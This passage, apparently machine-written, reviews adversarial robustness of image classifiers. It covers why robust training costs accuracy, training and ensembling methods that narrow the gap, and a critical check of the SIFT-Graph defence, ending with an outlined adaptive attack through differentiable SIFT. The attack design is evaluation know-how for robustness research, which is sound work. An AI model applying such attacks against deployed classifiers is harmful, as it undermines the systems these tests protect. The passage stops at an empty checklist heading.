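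If an attempt costs half the reward, attacking the standard network is worthwhile and attacking the robust one is not. A defender who always used the robust network would face no attacks, and would then do better with the standard one. In the model's equilibrium, the defender randomly chooses the standard network for about 26% of inputs and the attacker alters 3.4% of all inputs, provided that attackers can reach at least that many. Few defenders know an attacker's costs well enough to use this strategy. A more practical approach is to estimate the largest share of inputs that attackers could plausibly control and compare it with q*, calculated using the robust accuracy under the strongest known attack.

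## Why robustness costs accuracy and how to lose less

Researchers disagree about why robust networks lose clean accuracy. The definitions of clean and robust accuracy alone do not require a loss, since a network could in principle make no errors with or without an attack. Developers can reduce the loss if it comes from too few training images or a poor training method, but no training method will remove a loss that is inherent in the data.

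### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The reliable feature x₁ equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

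Suppose d is 3,072 and η is 3/√d, or about 0.054. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, about 0.108, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average then gives the wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The same budget is far too small to change the reliable feature from +1 to −1.

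Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier on this task:

1. Let u be the classifier's error rate when x₁ is right and v its error rate when x₁ is wrong, averaged over both classes. Its standard error is pu + (1 − p)v. Call the largest value allowed for this error δ.
2. The attacker gives the weak features the distribution of the other class. An input whose x₁ is right now looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier gives such inputs the other class's label except at rate v, so it classifies the attacked input correctly only at rate v.
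3. By the same reasoning, it classifies an attacked input whose x₁ is wrong correctly only at rate u. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pv + (1 − p)u.
4. When p is at least one half, this is no more than p/(1 − p) times the standard error. Robust accuracy is therefore at most δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 1%) has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% standard accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using x₁ alone. More training data cannot change these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built from the exact data distribution.

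The result depends on two assumptions. The weak features must contain information about the label that the reliable feature lacks, and the attacker must be able to reverse all of them within the budget.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such weak features in real images. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change. To test whether useful but non-robust features exist in CIFAR-10, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

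1. Take a training image and choose a new label for it.
2. Attack a standard network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until it predicts the new label.
3. Save the altered image with that label, although a person still sees the original object.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

With random labels, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy. Visible features may explain a little of this, because the attack could slightly strengthen them too. In a second version, every image got the label of the next class in the list. A network that relied on the visible object would answer wrongly almost every time, yet accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. When Ilyas and colleagues made the second set by attacking a robust network instead, accuracy was only 5.8%.

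They also did the reverse, removing non-robust features from the training set. Starting from unrelated images, they changed the pixels until a robust network's final features matched those of the training images. A network trained normally on the resulting images had 85.40% clean accuracy and 48.20% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.25% and 4.49% for one trained the same way on the original images. The removal thus made the network more robust but less accurate, as in the task by Tsipras and colleagues.

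These experiments explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks, but they do not prove that a robust network must be less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and robust.

Adversarial examples also have causes other than non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since useful features should also let a network learn good representations by other training methods.

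### Classes further apart than the budget

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the loss of accuracy is not inherent in image data. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 within the training set, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031, and 0.220 between test and training images. Three other datasets gave similar results after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

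If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and resists every change of size up to r. It chooses the class that contains the nearest possible image. A change of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so the classification stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the attack budget.

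The theorem is correct, but it applies to all images that could occur, while the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy on the full distribution. They expect ambiguous images to be too rare to matter in the test sets. They also point out that the classes in the task by Tsipras and colleagues overlap, because normal distributions are unbounded.

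However, their measurement could not detect that overlap. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from that task, with d = 3,072, the closest two inputs from different classes would be about 3.8 apart, 35 times the budget at which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single value, and among thousands of noisy values at least one will nearly always differ a lot. Large distances between sampled images are therefore weak evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists for new images.

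Some images may also have no certain label, such as the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that this uncertainty limits certified robust accuracy, because a classifier must correctly label every image near the original. The classifier in Yang's theorem would still give the invalid images their original labels, so it could get a perfect benchmark score even though people would disagree with some of its labels.

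### Too few training images

A classifier that is both robust and accurate may exist but be hard to find with limited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) analyses this for linear regression, where the true rule makes no errors with or without an attack. Even in that setting, adding altered examples with correct labels to the training data can make the learned rule worse.

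Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the value 1. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the data chooses y = x₃. An altered version of the example, (1, 1, 0), also has the value 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which wrongly give half of x₁'s weight to x₂. If the features of new inputs are independent with mean zero, and x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10, adding the altered example raises the mean squared error from 1 to 2.75.

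Unlabelled inputs can prevent this, because they show how much each feature varies. Robust self-training fits both examples but otherwise keeps its predictions on unlabelled inputs as close as possible to those of the ordinary rule. Here the weights become about 0.91, 0.09 and 1, and the error falls to 0.09.

Experiments with neural networks suggest that limited data explains much of the loss. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on training and test images in CIFAR-10:

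| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The adversarially trained network loses almost no clean accuracy on its training images but loses ten points on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Consistent with this, adding the generated images described earlier improved both clean and robust accuracy for the same architecture.

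One result by Tsipras and colleagues does not fit well with the idea that a shortage of data is the only cause of the accuracy loss, since the loss should then shrink with more images. On small subsets of the training data, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and the loss appeared only as the subsets grew. But these experiments stopped at the size of the ordinary training sets, far below the millions of images that later studies generated.

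### Which explanations are compatible

| Explanation | Main assumption | Does an accurate, robust classifier exist? | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Only features that the attacker can reverse supply the last few points of accuracy | No | Not beyond the limit |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary training uses every predictive feature | Possibly | Not without robust training |
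| Yang and colleagues | Distances between sampled images represent the full distribution | Yes | Yes, if it improves generalisation |
| *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* | The true rule is robust, but the data also fit other rules | Yes | Yes |

The account by Tsipras and colleagues contradicts those that assume a perfect classifier exists for the same dataset and budget. The evidence for non-robust features is compatible with both views, and also with a shortage of data, because a network may need many more images to replace those features with robust ones.

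The causes can also differ from image to image. A perturbation of up to 8/255 may be harmless for a clear photograph of a truck but enough to make a blurred horse look like a dog. The most plausible account for CIFAR-10 is therefore that limited data and imperfect training cause most of the present loss, and that ambiguous images may cause a smaller loss that no method can remove.

### Two 2026 studies of sensitivity

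A related explanation is that accurate networks have to react to small differences between classes, so they also react to small attacks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller adversarial changes tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted ℓ∞ curve, the size of the change needed falls by about half as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

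Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 90.47% to 95.63% by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into the images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 0.01% to 0.00%. They describe this as a loss of robustness, but both networks had practically none at that perturbation budget, so the comparison cannot show how much was lost. Much smaller budgets would give a clearer answer.

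The attacker in this experiment could also change the inserted pixels. When Bai and colleagues reset these pixels to their constant values after the attack, accuracy under AutoAttack returned to 86.25%. Most of the damage therefore came through pixels that contain no information about the label. Ordinary training never varies these pixels, so it does nothing to stop the network from reacting strongly to changes in them. This weakness differs from the one Ilyas and colleagues found, which involves predictive features.

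The 86.25% is not evidence of a defence, because in practice the system would insert the constant pixels itself and an attacker would use the whole perturbation budget on the original ones. Bai and colleagues did not test this attack, and they do not claim that the defence is undefeatable. A weaker ten-step attack lowered accuracy to 60.02%, further than AutoAttack did, which shows that the stronger attacks were poorly suited to the reset. The gain in clean accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the enlarged images were 160 pixels wide instead of 32. Enlarging them without constant pixels would be a useful control.

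Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attributes part of a classifier's sensitivity to its final layer. That layer normally scores each class by multiplying the image's feature vector by a weight vector for that class. Wang compares it with a layer that chooses the class whose typical feature vector, or prototype, is nearest to the image's. For a given change in the features, the distances usually change by a smaller percentage than the scores. Wang argues that this makes a distance-based layer more robust but less able to separate similar classes.

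However, the prediction changes only when one class's score overtakes another's, whatever the percentage change in either score. With fixed prototypes wᵢ, the nearest class is the one with the highest value of z·wᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖²/2, which is the score from an ordinary final layer with a constant added for each class. Any real advantage must therefore come from how training places the prototypes or shapes the features.

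Wang's own ablation on ImageNet supports the same conclusion. Replacing the final layer with a plain distance rule lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5% and robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. The full method, which combines fixed prototypes with prototypes computed from the current batch, reached 78.0% clean and 60.6% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the full method lowered the clean accuracy of four robust networks by 1.1 to 2.5 points and raised their measured robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points and robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

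These gains need independent testing, for the reasons given earlier. An image's label can also depend on the other images in its batch, as in mini-batch graphs.

### Budgets that trade robustness for accuracy

The simplest way to lose less clean accuracy is to train for a smaller budget. Tsipras and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of three budgets and tested it at the same budget. They also tried replacing half of each batch with unaltered images:

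| Budget | Clean, all attacked | Robust, all attacked | Clean, half attacked | Robust, half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

The standard network had 92.20% clean accuracy. Training for 4/255 instead of 8/255 recovers seven points of clean accuracy, but the network has no measured protection at 8/255. Mixing unaltered images into training at 8/255 raises clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Both methods give up robustness for clean accuracy, as lowering β in TRADES does.

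A developer can also set the budget separately for each image. MMA, a method from 2020, adapts it to the image's distance from the decision boundary, so that images close to the boundary receive smaller changes. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMA reaches 85.50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 37.20% under AutoAttack, while ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging reaches 83.50% and 49.89%. MMA thus gains two points of clean accuracy but loses more than twelve points of robustness, which is a poor trade for most uses.

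### Training changes that can improve both

A method improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy only if it raises one without lowering the other, for the same architecture and data. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did this in some of Yang and colleagues' experiments. When added to TRADES on SVHN with β = 3, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. When added to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. Dropout may help partly by reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does.

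Helper-based adversarial training, from 2021, is designed to stop the network from making the same prediction much further from an image than the budget requires. It doubles the length of each adversarial change and trains on the resulting image as an extra "helper" example. The helper example's label is a standard network's prediction for the image with the original, undoubled change. If the standard network classifies an attacked cat image as a dog, the helper example is labelled "dog", while the network being trained must still classify the image within the budget as a cat.

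*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) changes the definition of robust error instead. The usual definition requires the network's probabilities at every permitted image x′ to match the true probabilities at the original image x, but the true probabilities may differ between x and x′. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 90%, and a slightly altered version is a cat with probability 60%. A network that outputs both probabilities correctly has a KL divergence of 0.23 under the usual definition. The proposed self-consistent robust error, SCORE, compares the network at x′ with the true probabilities at x′, so the correct network has an error of zero. Nobody knows these true probabilities, so training has to approximate them.

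RobustBench has entries for both methods with one million generated images. The baselines below come from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and use the same architectures and number of generated images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | Helper-based | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% / 56.66% | 86.86% / 57.09% | – |
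| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% / 60.73% | 88.16% / 60.97% | 88.61% / 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% / 64.20% | – | 89.01% / 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 56.87% / 28.50% | 61.50% / 28.88% | – |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41% / 32.06% | – | 63.66% / 31.08% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 63.56% / 34.64% | – | 65.56% / 33.05% |

Helper-based training improves both clean and robust accuracy in all three comparisons. The robust gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points could be due to chance, but clean accuracy rises by 3.3 and 4.6 points on the smaller network. SCORE raises clean accuracy in all four comparisons and lowers robust accuracy in three, so it mostly exchanges one for the other. The developers chose their own training settings, which may account for some of these differences.

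Wang, Ye and colleagues tested which training images need the full budget. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Training on smaller changes to these images hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy, but reducing the changes to all the other images severely weakened robustness.

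Their method, robust alignment, therefore gives these boundary images a small fixed budget. It also adds a term to the loss that uses two differently cropped or recoloured copies of an image, a and b. If a′ and b′ are their attacked versions, the network's output on the blend

λa′ + (1 − λ)b′

should match λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b), the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies. The purpose is to let the network's internal features change gradually with the image, as long as its answer stays the same.

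| Dataset and network | PGD training, clean / AutoAttack | Robust alignment, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |

These are averages of three runs. Robust accuracy rises in every row, and clean accuracy rises or stays about the same, so the method improves on PGD training, but the gains are modest. Adding robust alignment to ReBAT, a stronger method that already averages weights, raised the clean accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%.

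### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Instead of looking for one network that does both jobs, a developer can combine two. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, mixes the probabilities of a standard and a robust network without retraining either:

f(x) = ln[(1 − α) · softmax(g(x)) + α · softmax(M(h(x)))].

Here g(x) and h(x) are the logits of the standard and the robust network, and α is the weight given to the robust one. M is a nonlinear function with parameters c, p and s. It normalises the robust network's logits, adds c, sets values that are still negative to nearly zero, raises the rest to the power p and multiplies them by s.

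An attacker can easily control the standard network, so α must be above one half. Let m be the gap between the robust network's probability for the correct class and its highest probability for any other class. The standard network can add at most 1 − α more to a wrong class's probability in the mixture than to the correct class's, so the mixture stays correct if αm is greater than 1 − α. With α = 0.6, m must exceed two thirds.

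The method relies on robust networks being more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong. The function M increases this difference. Suppose α is 0.6 and M simply squares the logits:

- **An attacked cat picture.** The robust network gives cat, dog and frog logits of 2, 1 and 0, while the attack makes the standard network certain of "dog". Without M, the mixture gives cat 0.40 and dog 0.55, which is wrong. Squaring the logits changes this to 0.56 for cat and 0.43 for dog.
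- **An unaltered cat picture.** The robust network wrongly prefers dog, with logits of 1.5 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for frog, and the standard network is certain of "cat". After squaring, the mixture gives cat 0.52 and dog 0.43, so the standard network still corrects the mistake.

Adaptive smoothing is a related method in which a third network sets the mixing weight for each image. Both methods have RobustBench entries that combine a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images. The leaderboard does not name the robust network, but only one separate, unmodified network in its CIFAR-100 table fits this description. That network, by Wang, Pang and colleagues, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

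| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust WideResNet-70-16 alone | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. It still trades robustness for clean accuracy, but at a much better rate than a smaller budget or MMA. By the break-even formula from the previous section, MixedNUTS makes fewer errors than the robust network alone unless attackers alter more than 90% of the inputs. On CIFAR-10, where there is less clean accuracy to regain, the threshold is 66%. Adaptive smoothing is better than MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100 only if attackers alter fewer than about 41% of inputs, and on CIFAR-10 it has almost no advantage.

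The mixture has to run both networks on every image. RobustBench marks it as using extra training data, so some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from data outside the CIFAR datasets. Its robust accuracies were measured by the method's own developers, using an adaptive version of AutoAttack. Anyone who builds a similar mixture should attack the combined model, including M.

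## Checking one graph-based defence step by step

*SIFT-Graph* (November 2025) adds a graph of image features to an ordinary classifier. The short workshop paper reports better robustness against white-box attacks without adversarial training, and "only a marginal drop in clean accuracy", but its abstract calls the results preliminary. In February 2026 the paper was still in its first version and its public record listed no code, so a tester would have to rebuild the defence from its description. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation.

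### How SIFT-Graph works

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, is a hand-designed algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image and describes their surroundings. The defence uses it as follows:

1. **Find keypoints.** SIFT blurs the image by different amounts and subtracts the blurred versions from each other. A keypoint is a place where this difference is higher, or lower, than at all nearby positions and scales.
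2. **Describe them.** Each keypoint becomes a node with 133 features. A standard SIFT descriptor supplies 128 of these, which record the directions of brightness changes around the point. The other five presumably give its position, size, orientation and strength.
3. **Connect them.** Edges join each keypoint to its five nearest neighbours.
4. **Combine their features.** In each layer of a five-layer graph attention network, every node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' features, with learned weights. The result for the whole graph is one vector, z_GAT.
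5. **Add the image features.** A ViT-B/16 or ResNet-50 turns the full image into a second vector of the same length, z_sem. A small network computes the logits from both vectors, placed end to end:

ŷ = W₂ · σ(W₁ [z_sem ‖ z_GAT] + b₁) + b₂.

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and σ is a nonlinear function. The developers start from a pretrained backbone and briefly train both branches jointly, using the cross-entropy loss.

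The defence relies on small pixel changes leaving the keypoints largely intact, so that the graph still supports the right class when an attack makes the backbone misclassify the image. But the whole graph comes from the submitted image, so an attacker who edits the pixels can influence every node. A PeerNet, by contrast, compares the image with others that the defender controls.

### Reading the tables

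The developers attacked the networks with PGD at budgets from 0.001 to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget of 0.0316 is close to the usual 8/255. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the backbone alone, then with the graph.

| ε | ε × 255 | CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.88% / 96.79% | 89.85% / 84.71% | 94.65% / 95.87% |
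| 0.0010 | 0.3 | 48.40% / 60.64% | 34.70% / 29.32% | 17.06% / 40.19% |
| 0.0018 | 0.5 | 33.60% / 57.37% | 28.25% / 26.39% | 10.56% / 31.81% |
| 0.0032 | 0.8 | 15.60% / 51.39% | 19.20% / 21.97% | 6.55% / 19.97% |
| 0.0056 | 1.4 | 4.10% / 41.06% | 9.22% / 15.19% | 1.25% / 9.79% |
| 0.0100 | 2.6 | 0.80% / 24.58% | 2.72% / 8.81% | 0.70% / 3.71% |
| 0.0316 | 8.1 | 0.00% / 2.78% | 0.07% / 1.54% | 0.23% / 0.68% |
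| 0.1000 | 25.5 | 0.00% / 0.07% | 0.03% / 0.15% | 0.00% / 0.20% |

The developers emphasise the result at a budget of 0.0056 (about 1.4/255), where adding the graph raises the ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 4.10% to 41.06%. At the usual budget, accuracy with the graph is 2.78%, so the paper's own figures rule out useful robustness there, even without a stronger attack.

The three smallest budgets are each below 1/255, the smallest change that an image stored with whole values from 0 to 255 can hold, so these rows matter only if the attacker can submit unrounded values.

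The text describes the ViT's robustness as better on every dataset and at every budget, but in the tables the graph lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the two smallest budgets, by 5.4 points at 0.001 and 1.9 points at 0.0018.

The loss of clean accuracy is marginal in only some of the tests. With the ViT, clean accuracy falls by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 4.2 on Tiny ImageNet and 5.1 on CIFAR-100, and the graph increases the number of errors on unaltered images by about half on both CIFAR datasets. With the ResNet-50, clean accuracy rises on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and falls by 1.8 points on CIFAR-100.

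If we take the ViT's figures at face value, the break-even formula implies that the graph reduces total errors on CIFAR-10 when attackers alter more than 2.9% of inputs at a budget of 0.0056, or more than 28% at 0.0316. On CIFAR-100, the thresholds for the same budgets are 46% and 78%.

Accuracy falls as the budget grows and is almost zero at 0.1, so the attack does not fail completely. But on CIFAR-10, the defended ViT loses 36 points between no attack and a budget of 0.001, and only three more when the budget nearly doubles to 0.0018. PGD may therefore be failing on a group of images for a reason unrelated to the budget, such as vanishing gradients. Plotting the loss for the images that the model still classifies correctly under attack would help to test this.

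The two networks also seem to have been tested on different numbers of images. All five non-zero accuracies of the plain ViT under attack on CIFAR-10 are multiples of 0.1%, as they would be with 1,000 images, while those of the defended ViT are not. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the plain ViT's 4.10% would be about 0.6 points, far too small to explain the 37-point gap.

### What the evaluation leaves out

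**The details of the attack.** The description of the experiments omits the norm, step size, number of steps, number of restarts and image size. The norm is probably ℓ∞, the usual choice for PGD at such budgets. A standard ViT-B/16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the developers may have enlarged the CIFAR images. An attack on the enlarged images could alter 150,528 values instead of 3,072, which would make the results hard to compare with RobustBench.

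The number of PGD steps can change the conclusion. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a similar defence in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* The defence classifies CIFAR-10 images from their edges, which it finds with a modified version of the hand-designed Canny edge detector and a small learned detector. At 8/255, its accuracy after ten PGD steps was 45.26%, almost the same as the 45.80% of an adversarially trained network. After forty steps, its accuracy was 33.08%, compared with 44.15% for the adversarially trained network.

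**AutoAttack.** The developers report only PGD results.

**The path of the gradient.** The developers explain that gradients pass through the backbone and the graph encoder during training, but not how the attack handled SIFT. By the chain rule, the full gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓL = J_semᵀ g_sem + J_GATᵀ g_GAT,

where g_sem and g_GAT are the gradients with respect to the two feature vectors, and J_sem and J_GAT contain the derivatives of those vectors with respect to the pixels. Common SIFT programs do not compute derivatives. Unless the developers used a differentiable version, the second term was missing and PGD attacked only the backbone.

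Suppose the final network adds the two branches' scores, and the backbone scores "cat" 4 points higher than "dog" while the graph scores it 1.5 points higher. An attack on the backbone alone has to shift the backbone's difference by more than 5.5 to change the prediction to "dog". If the attacker can also move the graph's difference to −1, a shift of just over 3 in the backbone is enough.

The developers may have made a worse error by computing the graph once from the unaltered image and reusing it for the attacked one. In that case, the attacker could not change half of the classifier's input. The published description does not specify whether they did this.

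The developers compare the defended network, which had extra fine-tuning and a new final classifier, with the original checkpoint. Either change could by itself affect accuracy under PGD. A fair baseline would have the same fine-tuning and final classifier, but a constant vector in place of z_GAT.

**An adversarially trained network.** *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), which *SIFT-Graph* cites, reports that a ViT-B adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has robust accuracy under AutoAttack comparable to that of a WideResNet-34-10. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset than Tiny ImageNet, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reports 69.10% clean accuracy and 34.62% under AutoAttack at 4/255 for a ViT-B after only ten epochs of adversarial training. The ViT with SIFT-Graph keeps 8.96% accuracy under attack on Tiny ImageNet at about 2.6/255.

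SIFT-Graph also compares poorly at small budgets. The CIFAR-10 network that Tsipras and colleagues trained for 2/255 kept 69.92% accuracy at that budget, while SIFT-Graph keeps 41.06% even at the smaller budget of 1.4/255. SIFT-Graph has the higher clean accuracy of the two, but the adversarially trained ViT-L/2 described earlier has clean accuracy within about a point of SIFT-Graph's and is far more robust. The ViT-L/2 is larger and had much more training data, so the comparison with it is useful for choosing a classifier but does not isolate the effect of the graph.

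### How stable SIFT features are under attack

Evidence from image retrieval partly supports the idea behind the defence. *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (Do, Kijak and colleagues, 2010) tested an attack that deletes keypoints by adding a small patch around each one. At its weakest setting, the attack removed an average of 149 of 1,034 keypoints per image, with a root-mean-square pixel change of about 0.7/255. But it also created 109 new keypoints, mostly close to the old ones and with similar descriptors. Even when the attack removed 84% of the keypoints, the retrieval system found the original among 100,000 pictures.

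CIFAR-10 images have much less redundancy. The images in that experiment were 512 pixels on the longer side, while CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square. At the same density, a CIFAR-10 image would have only about five keypoints, too few for each to have five neighbours. The actual number depends on the detector's settings and on whether the image is enlarged first, but losing one keypoint could change a large part of such a small graph.

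The attack also aimed only to delete keypoints, and it did not use a classifier's gradients to find the most damaging changes. *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013) went further by adding false keypoints with descriptors that no longer matched the originals. According to that paper, most attacks on SIFT noticeably degrade the image. Neither paper used an ℓ∞ budget, so neither shows how much damage an attack could do within 8/255.

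*SIFT-Graph* also cites work on edge detection, but learned edge detectors can be attacked too. In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) reduced one detector's F-score, a measure of how well it finds edges, from 0.775 to 0.332 at 8/255. At 16/255, images altered to fool the detector also reduced the accuracy of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, from 71.3% to 14.3%. Low-level features are therefore not automatically robust.

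The best evidence for combining features comes from Sun and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, their classifier kept 36.31% accuracy under 40-step PGD with the modified Canny edges alone, 0.82% with learned edges alone and 33.08% with both. Adding the learned edges raised clean accuracy from 67.85% to 79.21%. A combined network can thus keep much of the robustness of its more robust branch, at least under that attack. Whether SIFT-Graph does so depends on how much its final network relies on the graph.

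### An adaptive attack in outline

The following attack is only a proposed design. It uses BPDA, with a differentiable version of SIFT as the approximation. The defence appears to make no random choices at test time, so the attack should not need EOT.

1. **Check the rebuilt defence.** Reproduce the published clean accuracy and PGD results. Then give each image the graph of an image from another class and count how often the answer changes. This is outside the threat model, but it measures how much the classifier uses the graph.
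2. **Attack the backbone alone.** Alter images until the equally fine-tuned backbone misclassifies them, then submit them to the full defence. Run Square on the full defence as well.
3. **Hold the graph fixed.** Compute it from the original image and run PGD on the combined network, changing only the backbone's features. For the final score, recompute the graph from the attacked image.
4. **Attack through SIFT.** At each step, find the real keypoints and neighbours, hold these choices fixed for the backward pass, and differentiate the descriptors with respect to the pixels. A further term in the loss can strengthen or weaken the response at chosen points, to create or remove keypoints.
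5. **Use the combined output in the loss.** Maximise the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and repeat the attack for each wrong class. If this stalls, try to match the combined feature vector of an image from another class.
6. **Increase the effort.** Add steps and restarts until accuracy levels off, then combine the attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does.

Riba, Mishkin and colleagues (2019) provide the tools for step 4 in *Kornia*, which includes differentiable keypoint detectors and SIFT descriptors. As a demonstration, they altered two photographs of different scenes until a standard matching program found corresponding points in them. The attack penalised larger changes but set no limit on their size, and the changes were visible. The demonstration therefore shows that gradients through SIFT can guide an attack, but not that they are enough when the changes must be small.

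A failed transfer attack would be weak evidence for the defence. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computed attacks through a learned imitation of the Canny detector and found that they did not transfer to the real one. It attributes this to Canny's binary output. Sun and colleagues instead used BPDA with a differentiable version of Canny. They reduced the accuracy of a classifier based on ordinary Canny edges from 88.32% to 39.99% on Fashion-MNIST at 25/255.

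| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Another class's graph rarely changes the answer | The classifier hardly uses the graph |
| The equally fine-tuned backbone is just as robust | The gain came from the training or the new final network |
| Square or transferred images beat the published PGD attack | The original attack was too weak, or the gradients misled it |
| Attacking through SIFT lowers accuracy well below the fixed-graph result | The graph is vulnerable, and a test that ignores its gradient overstates robustness |
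| Every attack leaves accuracy above that of the fine-tuned backbone, and extra effort changes little | The graph probably gives a real gain at that budget |

The last result is possible at budgets of one or two steps out of 255. It would justify further study of the graph, perhaps as an addition to adversarial training.

### A checklist for similar papers

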